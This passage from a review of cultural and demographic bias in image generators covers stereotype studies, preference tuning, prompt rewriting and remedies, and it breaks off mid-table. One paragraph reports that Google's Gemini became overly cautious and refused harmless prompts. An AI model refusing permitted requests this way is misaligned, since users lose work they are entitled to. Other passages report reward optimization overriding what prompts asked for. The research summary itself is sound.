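Attributes stereotypical of a nationality were about three times as likely to appear as random ones, and 27 times as likely for Nigerians. The ratios for single nationalities are unstable because each has only 15 pictures and some have very few attributes. For Swedes and Togolese, raters found no random attributes, which makes the ratio infinite.

The threefold difference shows that the pictures fit common stereotypes, but it doesn't measure how far they depart from reality. SeeGULL includes physical descriptions that apply to many people in a country, such as dark skin for Sudanese people, along with demeaning ones such as "poor" for Bangladeshis. An accurate set of portraits from Sudan would also show dark skin more often than a random attribute such as "blonde haired".

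Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence of a problem in a second experiment, which compared pictures for a neutral prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person", with pictures for prompts that added a stereotypical attribute, such as "poor", or a non-stereotypical one, such as "rich". For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the neutral pictures were closer to the stereotypical ones. The model also made some groups look poor even when the prompt included "rich". Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different.

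The comparison used CLIP to measure similarity. CLIP may be less sensitive to differences among pictures of Bangladeshis than among pictures of Swiss people, which would exaggerate the effect. But the effect is also visible in the published examples, so CLIP's weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

Surveys of this kind can find only the stereotypes on their list. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, instead asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to say what good and bad pictures of their cultures looked like. The participants included academics, museum and arts workers, and people with no professional connection to culture. Each attended two 90-minute group discussions, suggesting prompts after the first and commenting on pictures from four models in the second.

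The participants judged accuracy only where a subject has a well-known appearance, such as Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore. For other subjects, they accepted that many depictions were possible, since a South Asian family could look many different ways, and they cared about whose view the picture reflected. One Pakistani participant wanted to know whether a model would recognise a historical figure or event, and then asked, "Do you get a kind of Orientalist, portraiture rendering?" The participant was contrasting this with a picture closer to South Asia's own ways of depicting such subjects.

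Qadri and colleagues describe three kinds of failure raised in these discussions: models did not produce South Asian subjects, fell back on dominant cultures, and repeated familiar tropes. They call the overall effect an outsider's gaze and connect it to a long history of Western media showing South Asia as poor, diseased or exotic. On this view, a generated picture can do harm by adding to the many similar pictures people have already seen.

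Western dominance mattered, but so did dominance within the region, which surveys can easily miss if they treat each country as one culture. However, the 36 participants all spoke English, and the researchers note that this group may largely represent the urban upper class. The study was not designed to measure how often these failures occur.

### When a familiar symbol is what the user wants

Someone who asks for a picture of Mexico for a party invitation may well want a sombrero in it. Jha and colleagues write that they don't want models to avoid every stereotype, that not all the attributes they studied are undesirable, and that the right choice depends on how people will use the picture.

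The *CulturalFrames* ratings give this objection some support. Raters often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Brazilian" in the prompt as badly depicted because the picture had nothing specific to the country or because they couldn't relate to what it showed. European and South American raters had trouble finding anything that identified their countries. A model that removed every familiar symbol would probably get more of these complaints. A picture's overall score also correlated only weakly with the presence of a stereotype (−0.21), but strongly with how well the picture matched the prompt (0.68).

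One reply is that local detail differs from stereotype. For example, a Japanese rater can want a correct greeting in a suitable room without wanting cherry blossom in every picture. The groups of raters who asked for more local detail also flagged 10% to 16% of each model's pictures as stereotypical, most often in Japan and Iran.

Another is that users should be able to get the model to leave the symbol out. A sombrero could be a reasonable guess at what the user wants from "a Mexican person", but showing poverty for "a rich Bangladeshi person" contradicts the prompt. Variety also matters, because a single picture of an old Indian car is harmless, but hundreds of similar ones may not be. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their raters couldn't judge such patterns because they saw only one picture per model for each prompt.

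People may also want deliberately unrealistic pictures. Kannen and colleagues give the example of the Taj Mahal in a desert, which is fine as art but misleading in a travel guide. So the right response to the same prompt can depend on a purpose that isn't stated in the prompt.

### Prompts in other languages

The surveys described so far used English prompts. Prompts in another language could produce different images, either because the model interprets the words less accurately or because it uses the language as a cue to the culture the user has in mind.

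A model trained on captions in several languages may learn to associate a prompt's language with a culture. LAION's Spanish captions, for example, name places in South America far more often than its English captions do. Shi and colleagues therefore expect a picture to contain details that suit the social and cultural setting of the prompt's language. They tested two multilingual models with local-language prompts that named only an object, and the pictures reflected the matching culture more often than expected by chance.

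The prompt's language may not explain all of that difference, since some objects would look Turkish or Japanese whatever the language. A better test would translate one object's name into many languages and compare the pictures. Even then, language would be an unreliable guide to what users want, because Spanish speakers live in both Madrid and Mexico City, and many Nigerians and Indians write prompts in English.

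*When Cultures Meet* (2025) points out that most text-to-image systems and tests still focus on a few widely used languages. This also limits who takes part in the research. The raters for CUBE and the participants in the South Asian discussions all had to know English, so people who use only Amharic or Bengali had little chance to say what these systems get wrong.

### What newer systems have changed

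Newer commercial systems follow culturally specific prompts better than the open models that researchers usually study. In *CulturalFrames*, GPT-Image made the fewest errors, and about half of them concerned things the prompt hadn't stated. The open models had more trouble with stated details than with unstated ones. This suggests that literal mistakes are becoming less common while gaps in cultural knowledge remain. But the comparison covers systems from 2024 and 2025, and it can't be combined with the older surveys to measure progress because the prompts, raters and scales differ.

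Models have improved less clearly on stereotyping. FLUX.1 [dev], an open model, had the lowest rate of pictures flagged as stereotypical, and the commercial models scored as more stereotypical in six of the ten countries. A model that has learned more about a country may also have learned more clichés about it. In a CLIP comparison, Imagen 3's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct groups, while those of other regions overlapped.

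*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models for narrow defaults: Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Chinese model Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompts described personal values, such as "a successful person" or "an unsuccessful person", rather than countries. Each model generated 50 pictures for each of 140 prompts, for a total of 28,000 pictures.

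An AI model described each picture, and a program grouped the descriptions into 121 recurring types of scene. The researchers then calculated how many types each model effectively used for a prompt:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_c \pi_c^2}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of pictures that show scene type $c$. The result is 1 if all 50 pictures show the same type and 5 if they are spread evenly over five types. The average for the positive values was 4.69. Counting scenes as the same when they differed only in details such as the person's gender or clothes lowered the average to 3.50.

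For "a successful person", 62.8% of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk. That share alone keeps the effective number of scene types below about 2.5. Men made up 82.3% of the people pictured as ambitious, while women appeared more often in scenes of pleasure and leisure, frequently on a beach or with a drink.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, produced the most varied scenes, averaging 7.64 types. The other three models averaged between 3.30 and 4.14, with no significant difference between them. The newer models were therefore less varied on this test, and Qwen-Image, the Chinese model, was no more varied than the American commercial one. The results don't show whether Qwen-Image's offices or beaches look Chinese, because the researchers didn't identify where the scenes were set.

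For comparison, the team used an earlier international survey in which people listed situations where particular values mattered to them. By the same measure, people's answers covered about 15 situations per value, compared with 3.5 for the models. For success, people mentioned sports training and exams as well as careers. However, people could describe any situation they liked, while the models had to draw "a person", and many people naturally give more varied answers than one model does.

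### Evidence of harm

Researchers give several reasons to expect harm from these patterns. Basu, Babu and Pruthi argue that people in poorly represented places will probably find the systems unpleasant to use, and that the bias will spread when developers train other systems on generated pictures. Kannen and colleagues point out that people increasingly learn about other cultures through search, online education and travel planning, where companies are adding generative AI. Nayak and colleagues warn that inaccurate pictures in advertising and teaching could reinforce stereotypes or exclude people. None of the three studies measured these effects.

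Qadri and colleagues collected testimony that comes closer to direct evidence. South Asian participants connected the pictures to marginalisation they already experienced. This shows that people who know the history can find such pictures harmful, but it does not show how often other viewers feel the same way or whether the pictures change what outsiders believe.

The *ViSAGe* figures on offence are also indirect. Jha and colleagues combined how often stereotypes appeared in the pictures with ratings of how offensive those stereotypes are as words, but nobody rated how offensive the pictures themselves were. The scores were higher for people from Africa, South America and South East Asia, and among the lowest for Australians and Scandinavians. In Bayramli and colleagues' survey, all 30 raters said that none of the pictures were inappropriate or disturbing, but those pictures showed buildings,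 clothes and food, and the researchers had checked them beforehand.

None of these studies tested whether generated pictures affect viewers' beliefs, or how well the pictures work in news, health information or teaching. To test beliefs, researchers could randomly assign people to see either the generated pictures of Indian cars or a representative set of photographs, then ask both groups what share of Indian cars are old. For health information, they could compare how well patients understand, and how much they trust, a leaflet with generic generated pictures and one with accurate local pictures.

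## What preference tuning and prompt rewriting add

After pretraining, developers usually tune an image generator towards pictures that people prefer. Many commercial services also rewrite each prompt before generating an image. Both steps can strengthen biases from the training data or introduce new ones.

### Learning from people's choices

Preference tuning starts with people comparing two pictures made for the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that scores pictures, to predict which picture people will pick. They then have the generator produce pictures, score these with the reward model, and adjust the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. *SPROUT* (2026) describes preference tuning as a standard approach and notes that reward models or hand-written checks can also supply the comparisons.

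For each comparison, the usual training loss for a reward model is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,x_+)-r(c,x_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $r(c,x)$ is the score of picture $x$ for prompt $c$, $x_+$ is the picture the person chose, and $x_-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person chooses $x_+$. Chang and Chen used the same loss to train their model for scoring cultural accuracy.

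Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a house with a lawn to one without. The ideal scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. What tuning does with that small difference depends on how far developers let the generator move from its original behaviour. With one common penalty for moving away, the best possible tuned model is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

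where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. If the original model draws a lawn half the time, the tuned model draws one 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, 69% at $\beta=0.5$ and 98% at $\beta=0.1$. A mild majority preference can therefore almost eliminate the alternative.

### Loss of variety

Experiments on full-sized models show a similar loss. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared FLUX.1 [dev] with versions tuned to score well on the reward model HPS-v2.1. The 3,200 test prompts asked for particular faces, art styles, layouts or kinds of lighting. In the table, lower numbers mean more variety for faces, but higher numbers mean more variety in the next three columns.

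| Version | Faces | Art styles | Layouts | Lighting and tone | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward score and reduced variety on every measure. They produced nearly identical faces even when the prompts described different people. SRPO increased variety on three of the four measures, but its reward score fell below the original model's, so it may have optimized less strongly for the reward. The team's own method raised both the reward score and variety, which suggests that the loss of variety is avoidable, although the team also designed the test.

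### Which people and looks score well

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether reward models favour some groups of people. They began with pictures of people of different races, for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score, leaving the generator's weights unchanged. With a reward model called HPS, 89% of the pictures that had shown someone who wasn't White ended up showing a White person, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 76% for the reward model ImageReward and 36% for CLIP.

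When the team changed the noise to lower the reward score instead of raising it, the people who weren't White mostly stayed that way. The return to the generator's default therefore depended on raising the score, not just on changing the noise. The experiment doesn't show to what extent retraining a generator would have the same effect.

HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest in sets of closely matched pictures, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". Raising the score from another reward model, PickScore, tended to sexualise women. It increased the share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

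Direct comparisons before and after tuning show a smaller effect on race. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two video generators with versions tuned with the help of image reward models. For prompts that mentioned only "a person", the reported scores imply that White people appeared in about 97% of one generator's videos before tuning and 98% after, and in about 89% of the other's both times. The paper reports a fall for the second generator, but its scores before and after tuning use different baselines, which depend on how many groups appeared. When prompts named an ethnicity but no gender, the share of men rose from 74% to 76% for one generator and from 88% to 92% for the other.

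Reward models also favour attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face in the set. This effect was weaker but still present when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

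When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the reward model HPS-v2.1, the faces it generated became younger and more often female. Optimizing for HPS-v2.1 could also override a prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", adjusting PixArt-α's noise to raise the HPS-v2.1 score increased the average predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Who the raters were

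Little is publicly known about the raters' cultures. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), the source of PickScore's training data, collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 unpaid users of a web app, and the dataset conceals their identities. For a newer reward model, *HPSv3* (2025) reports that 56% of the raters were women and 89% were aged 18 to 40. They included students, artists, teachers and engineers, but the description doesn't give their countries. It presents the mix as a good way to capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

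Of the newly rated pairs, HPSv3's developers kept only those with a confidence score of at least 0.95. This removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people really disagree. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that unconventional tastes would show up in those disagreements. They report that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures can score 10 to 15.

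None of these experiments measured how tuning affects dishes, garments or buildings. A rater who has never seen banku will probably choose the more appetising picture of the dumpling over the more accurate one, and tuning would then reward the generic version, though this is untested.

### How services rewrite prompts

Many commercial services pass the user's prompt to a language model, which expands it before the image generator receives it. This can help because short prompts leave many details unspecified, but the language model then has to choose those details.

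Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the rewritten text itself. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, politics and celebrations. Each had an English baseline that named no place, such as "a living room", and 31 versions that named a place in a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They submitted all 8,960 versions, in 15 languages, to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

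One Arabic prompt was used to request a DALL-E 3 image of a person doing sports in Egypt. The revised prompt described the person running beside the Nile while "the historic pyramids loom in the background under a cloudless sky". In response to a prompt for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

Urman and colleagues measured how heavily the systems marked each place as different by calculating the distance in meaning between each revised prompt and its revised baseline (one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings). The United States was closest to the baseline in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish-language prompts about Finland were furthest away, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places also scored high.

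Language may explain part of this gap, because the baseline, American and British prompts were all in English, while the Finnish ones were translated. But Germany had the third-lowest score, so language is unlikely to explain all of it. A high score isn't necessarily bad, because a Finnish living room should differ from an American one.

The next measure captures how narrow the added vocabulary is. It averages two fractions:

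$$\text{flattening}=\tfrac12\,(\text{prevalence}+\text{spread})$$

Prevalence is the share of unique added words that are distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and Finland scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77% to 96% of their prompts received at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest.

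The most flattened places were rich European countries, which doesn't fit a simple division between the West and the rest. They rank highest partly because the formula is a plain average of prevalence and spread, so high spread can make up for low prevalence, although Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both to be high.

They then read the 20 most distinctive words for each place to judge whether they were stereotypes. Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". Lists of distinctive words tend to contain clichés, and even the American list for DALL-E 3 had "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". Stronger evidence of stereotyping is that, for some places, such words appeared in prompts about almost any subject.

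### Testing whether the rewriting changes the pictures

When a system adds "pyramid" to a prompt and then draws one, it might have drawn the pyramid without the addition. To test the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues used prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with GPT-Image's revisions of them. They gave both versions to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, FLUX.2 [dev] and SDXL Lightning, and kept all other settings the same. Another AI model described the pictures, and the team counted the words in its descriptions. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained each word.

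| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| UK: "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia: "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

This supports a causal claim because the pictures in each pair differ only in their prompts. The image model's biases affect both pictures, so they can't explain a consistent difference between them.

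The image models contributed stereotypes of their own, especially for India, where they drew bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts. The revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In the commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive in the revised prompts. Much of what distinguishes the pictures may therefore come from the image model.

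The experiment also used only one rewriting model, the small GPT-5.4 nano, and neither image model was the one GPT-Image uses. A smaller test with Swiss prompts in German, French and Italian found that rewriting changed the pictures beyond the effect of language. The result is firm for these English prompts, but the size of the effect could differ in the commercial systems and for the other places.

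### Instructions to show a range of people

Prompt revision can also counteract default bias. DALL-E 3 rewrote the baseline prompt "a family" to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. These details don't contradict the original prompt, which left everyone's appearance open. The same approach fails when the prompt implies who should appear.

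In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users shared historically inaccurate ones, including Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

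Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but that a prompt for a particular kind of person or a historical setting should produce an accurate picture. In his account, he referred only to "tuning" and didn't say whether Google rewrote the prompts, changed the model or did both.

According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites prompts partly to give people specific attributes, remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically. Access to the rewriting process varies among current systems. OpenAI lets developers choose which language model rewrites prompts for GPT-Image. With DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, Urman and colleagues could read the revised prompts but could not control how the systems produced them. People who use the ordinary web interfaces usually cannot see the revised prompt or turn revision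 off.

### What final images cannot reveal

An audit of only the final pictures can show that a service is biased, but not which step needs fixing. For example, DALL-E 3's failure to draw a jebena could come from an image model that never learned what the pot looks like or from a revised prompt that described it wrongly. More training photographs would help only in the first case. If revised prompts include pyramids behind every Egyptian, an image model that follows prompts more closely will draw the pyramids more reliably.

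Testing an image model without its rewriting step has the opposite weakness, because it misses whatever that step adds to the pictures real users get. Refusals can also skew a collection of pictures. DALL-E 3 blocked 72% of the political prompts about China and under 17% of those about the English-speaking countries, so a collection of its pictures would underrepresent Chinese politics for reasons unrelated to what the model can draw.

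To separate the steps, auditors need the original prompt, the revised prompt and the picture. For preference tuning, they also need the model from before tuning. Auditors can lose access to revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but around March 2026 its programming interface began returning an empty string in place of the revised prompt.

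## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Changing the pretraining data takes the most time and computation, because developers have to train the model again. Fine-tuning a finished model takes minutes or hours, and a better prompt takes no training at all. The results of these quicker remedies also help to explain the errors. If a new prompt or seed is enough to produce a correct jebena, the model had already learned what one looks like, but if only training on new photographs helps, it probably had not.

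### Balancing the pretraining data

MetaCLIP evens out its data with the limit per phrase described earlier. Its list of phrases comes from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words. A program finds the listed phrases in every caption and counts the pairs that contain each one. If $n$ pairs contain a phrase and the limit is $t$, the program keeps each of them with probability

$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n}\right)$$

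With a limit of 20,000 pairs per phrase, a phrase with 500 pairs keeps them all, while a phrase with 2 million keeps about 1%. The common phrase goes from 4,000 times as frequent as the rare one to about 40 times as frequent.

The program gives an image-caption pair a separate chance of being kept for each listed phrase in its caption. It always keeps a pair captioned "jebena on a table" if "jebena" is on the list and rare. If the word isn't on the list, the program treats the pair as one more picture of a table and will probably drop it.

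*Demystifying CLIP Data*, the paper that introduced MetaCLIP, tested the method on ImageNet. A small model trained on 400 million unsorted English pairs classified 57.4% of the pictures correctly. Keeping only pairs that matched the list raised this to 60.8%, and balancing them raised it further. But these figures are averages over mostly familiar classes, so they don't show how much accuracy improved on the rare ones.

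Other attempts at balancing have failed. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the filtering benchmark, tried methods that dropped common examples and repeated rare ones many times. Training broke down with all of them, and the paper suggests that the repeats may have been the cause. MetaCLIP's method avoids this problem because it never repeats a pair.

Balancing by caption also does little for images with useless captions. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) gives "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018" as examples from its data. It proposes balancing the images as well as the captions, by grouping images that look alike and sampling from those groups. This could select a photograph of a jebena despite a meaningless caption, but an image generator still couldn't learn the pot's name from it.

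### Adding more of the world

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 300 languages. Each language has its own list of phrases, because a word such as "mit" means different things in German and English. Each also has its own limit, set so that rare phrases supply about 6% of the matches in every language. A single limit worked less well because it was too high for the smaller languages, so common phrases crowded out rare ones there. In a small model, separate limits raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

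The table shows the percentage of pictures that four versions of a larger model named correctly.

| Training data | Pairs seen in training | Dollar Street | Google Landmarks | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 37.2 | 52.8 | 93.4 |
| Non-English only | 17 billion | 35.7 | 68.6 | 91.7 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 37.2 | 65.8 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 37.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 |

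Training on worldwide data instead of English data raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points but did not change accuracy on household objects, with the amount of training held at 13 billion pairs. The English data had apparently covered too few landmarks. A Persian website is likely to name a tower in Tehran, but people everywhere have little reason to post and label a picture of their stove.

Training on worldwide data can lower scores on English tests unless developers also use a larger model and more training. Chuang and colleagues increased the training from 13 billion to 29 billion image-text pairs so that the model would still see as many English ones. Even so, switching from English to worldwide data lowered a medium-sized model's ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8%. A larger model's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.3% with the extra training, but fell to 79.5% when it was trained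 on only 13 billion worldwide pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more data alone helps. They trained some models on 100 billion different pairs and others on a random 10 billion, repeated ten times so that both groups had the same amount of training. The table shows the error rates of their largest models, in percent.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.6 | 24.9 |
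| Naming household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Naming landmarks | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Guessing the country of a GeoDE picture | 50.2 | 47.6 |

Across the standard tests, the difference between the two datasets was not statistically significant. On the cultural tests it was significant, but most of the gain was in recognising where a picture came from. Naming the objects in the picture improved by only about a point.

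The team also fitted curves to the errors during training to estimate how low they could go. For guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture, the estimated minimum error with 10 billion pairs was 56.4%, however long the model trained. The model trained on 100 billion pairs had already reached 53.7%. This suggests that the smaller dataset lacked the necessary pictures, although the 56.4% limit is an extrapolation.

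More data did not reduce gender bias. With either dataset, the largest model matched a random ImageNet picture with the label "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Changing the mix of data can help even when adding more data doesn't. The team raised seven rarer languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 0.8% of the data in total to 1% each. Results improved in those languages and fell slightly in the more common ones.

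All these experiments trained recognition models, not image generators. Chuang and colleagues suggest that their data could also help image generation, but they didn't test this. A text encoder trained on worldwide captions might represent the name "Milad Tower" better, but the image network would still need pictures of the tower to draw it.

### Fine-tuning on photographs chosen by local people

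Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, asked whether a small, carefully chosen set of pictures could improve an already trained model. For each of China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person chose 20 to 30 pictures, from Google searches or their own photographs, and wrote captions for them. This produced 134 to 189 pictures per country, covering subjects such as food, clothing, buildings and festivals.

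Ordinary fine-tuning on so few pictures can teach a model to reproduce them. To prevent this, the team also gave each photograph several plain, machine-written captions. A penalty kept the model's predictions for the detailed human caption close to those for the plain ones, so that the detailed caption did not just make the model reproduce the photograph.

The method also uses the original model's mistakes. For each photograph, the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws its own version with the same layout, from a plain caption followed by the country's name. Training then pulls the new model's picture $\hat{x}$ towards the photograph $x^+$ and away from the old model's version $x^-$:

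$$L=\max\big(d(\hat{x},x^+)-\lambda\,d(\hat{x},x^-)+m,\;0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between two pictures as measured by an image encoder, $\lambda$ sets the weight on the old model's picture, and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new picture is sufficiently closer to the photograph than to the old model's picture.

In the test, 51 people from the five countries ranked sets of four pictures, one from each version of the model, all made from the same prompt and seed. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best, and the last column shows the CLIP score, where higher is supposed to be better.

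| Version | Represents the culture | Least stereotypical | Least offensive | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 0.813 |
| Fine-tuned, with the copying penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 0.802 |
| Also compared with the photographs | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 | 0.800 |
| Also pushed away from the old pictures | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 | 0.799 |

Every addition improved the human rankings but slightly lowered the CLIP score, so a developer who relied on CLIP would have picked the version that people liked least. The full method came first in every country except India, where the version without the final step did slightly better in one analysis.

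Rankings only compare pictures with each other, so even the top-ranked one may be inaccurate. The tuned models also tended to make scenes look more modern. Liu and colleagues count this as reducing stereotypes, and it is probably better than showing run-down buildings, but modern scenes could become another narrow default.

The training took about 2.5 hours per country on a single graphics card. About 150 photographs can't show everything people in Nigeria wear, eat and build, so much of the improvement probably comes from redirecting the model towards things it could already draw. The method was designed for prompts that name a culture, and Liu and colleagues say that more varied pictures for open prompts remain a separate goal.

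### Choosing examples with a quiz

When fine-tuning a model on a single rare subject, the choice of photographs matters as much as their number. Ji and Adar used their quiz about a topic's visible features to rank up to 55 Wikimedia photographs for each of 60 topics. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the highest-ranked photographs and used the same quiz to grade the pictures it generated.

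| Pictures | Quiz answers correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Generated, no fine-tuning | 35.4 |
| Generated, tuned on 15 random photographs | 46.7 |
| Generated, tuned on the 2 best photographs | 50.0 |
| Generated, tuned on the 15 best photographs | 55.0 |
| Real photographs | 69.2 |

Because the same quiz was used to select the photographs and grade the results, its scores probably overstate the advantage of the selected photographs. The 11-point gain from random photographs doesn't have this problem, so it is good evidence that a few ordinary photographs can improve a model's pictures of a specific subject.

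Fine-tuning on 15 photographs took about 13 minutes on a laptop. At that rate, fine-tuning for all 300 artefacts in the CuRe benchmark would take about 65 hours, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The method needs good photographs of each subject, which are hardest to find for the rarest subjects, and a separate add-on for each topic. Even after fine-tuning, the model got details wrong on unique objects such as Donatello's *David*.

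The gain doesn't prove that the base model had never learned these subjects, because SeedSelect also improved pictures of rare subjects using a few photographs, without changing the model. Researchers could test this by running SeedSelect and fine-tuning on the same subjects with the same photographs. The subjects that improved only with fine-tuning would be the ones the base model most likely never learned.

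### Rewarding cultural accuracy

Preference tuning could reduce cultural errors if the reward model recognised them. Chang and Chen intended their scoring model for this use, and it matched human raters' choices more often than GPT-4o and VQAScore did. On the same picture pairs, PickScore agreed with the raters 68.0% of the time, while CLIP agreed 52.6% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

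Speed matters because preference tuning requires scoring very large numbers of pictures. The model takes 0.21 seconds per picture, so a million pictures would take about 58 hours on one graphics card. VQAScore takes 2.82 seconds per picture and would take more than a month for the same million.

The model's input includes a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals, and to give generic stereotypes lower scores. Without it, agreement with the raters fell from 83.5% to 74.7%. The drop may overstate the instruction's value, because the researchers trained the model with the instruction and removed it only for testing.

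Chang and Chen have not yet used the model to tune a generator, so its effect on generated pictures is unknown. The model might also reward a picture of a generic dumpling, as a human rater who has never seen banku might.

### Starting from something common

Other methods change how the model generates each picture without changing its weights. In *Rare-to-Frequent* (2025), Park and colleagues start from a common concept and move towards the rare one. For a prompt such as "a hairy frog", a language model generates a more common prompt, such as "a hairy animal". The early generation steps alternate between the two prompts, and the later steps use only the original. This gives the picture fur before the model's strong association between frogs and smooth skin can prevent it.

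The paper reports that the method's pictures matched unusual prompts better than those from existing models, including Stable Diffusion 3, by up to 28.1 percentage points. Since the method involves no training, the models must already have been able to draw these combinations. But frogs and hair are both familiar to the models. For "banku", the early steps could use "dumpling", which would keep the model from drawing a bank. The later steps would still depend on what the model had learned about "banku", so the result might well be another generic dumpling.

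### Steering towards less likely pictures

For an open prompt such as "a doctor", the aim is a wider range of pictures, not a more accurate one. MinorityPrompt adjusts the prompt to push the model towards pictures it rarely produces. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) tested this method on Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts about occupations and found that it barely changed the mix of people. A picture can be unlikely because of its lighting or camera angle and still show the same kind of person.

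The paper's own method gives the model more direct instructions about what to vary. It stores about 1,200 short facts about stereotypes, their opposites and cultural practices in a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements. For each prompt, a program retrieves the five most relevant facts, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version for bias, and the program accepts it only if it scores well enough and stays close to the original meaning. Otherwise the program tries again, up to five times.

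The paper measures variety with an effective number of groups, calculated like the Vendi score but with each group's share of the people shown in place of the eigenvalues. An automatic classifier sorts the people into seven racial categories, so the number ranges from 1, if everyone belongs to one category, to 7, if all seven appear equally often. On Stable Diffusion, MinorityPrompt raised this number by 0.03 and the knowledge-graph method raised it by 1.56. The next table shows the results on other generators.

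| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
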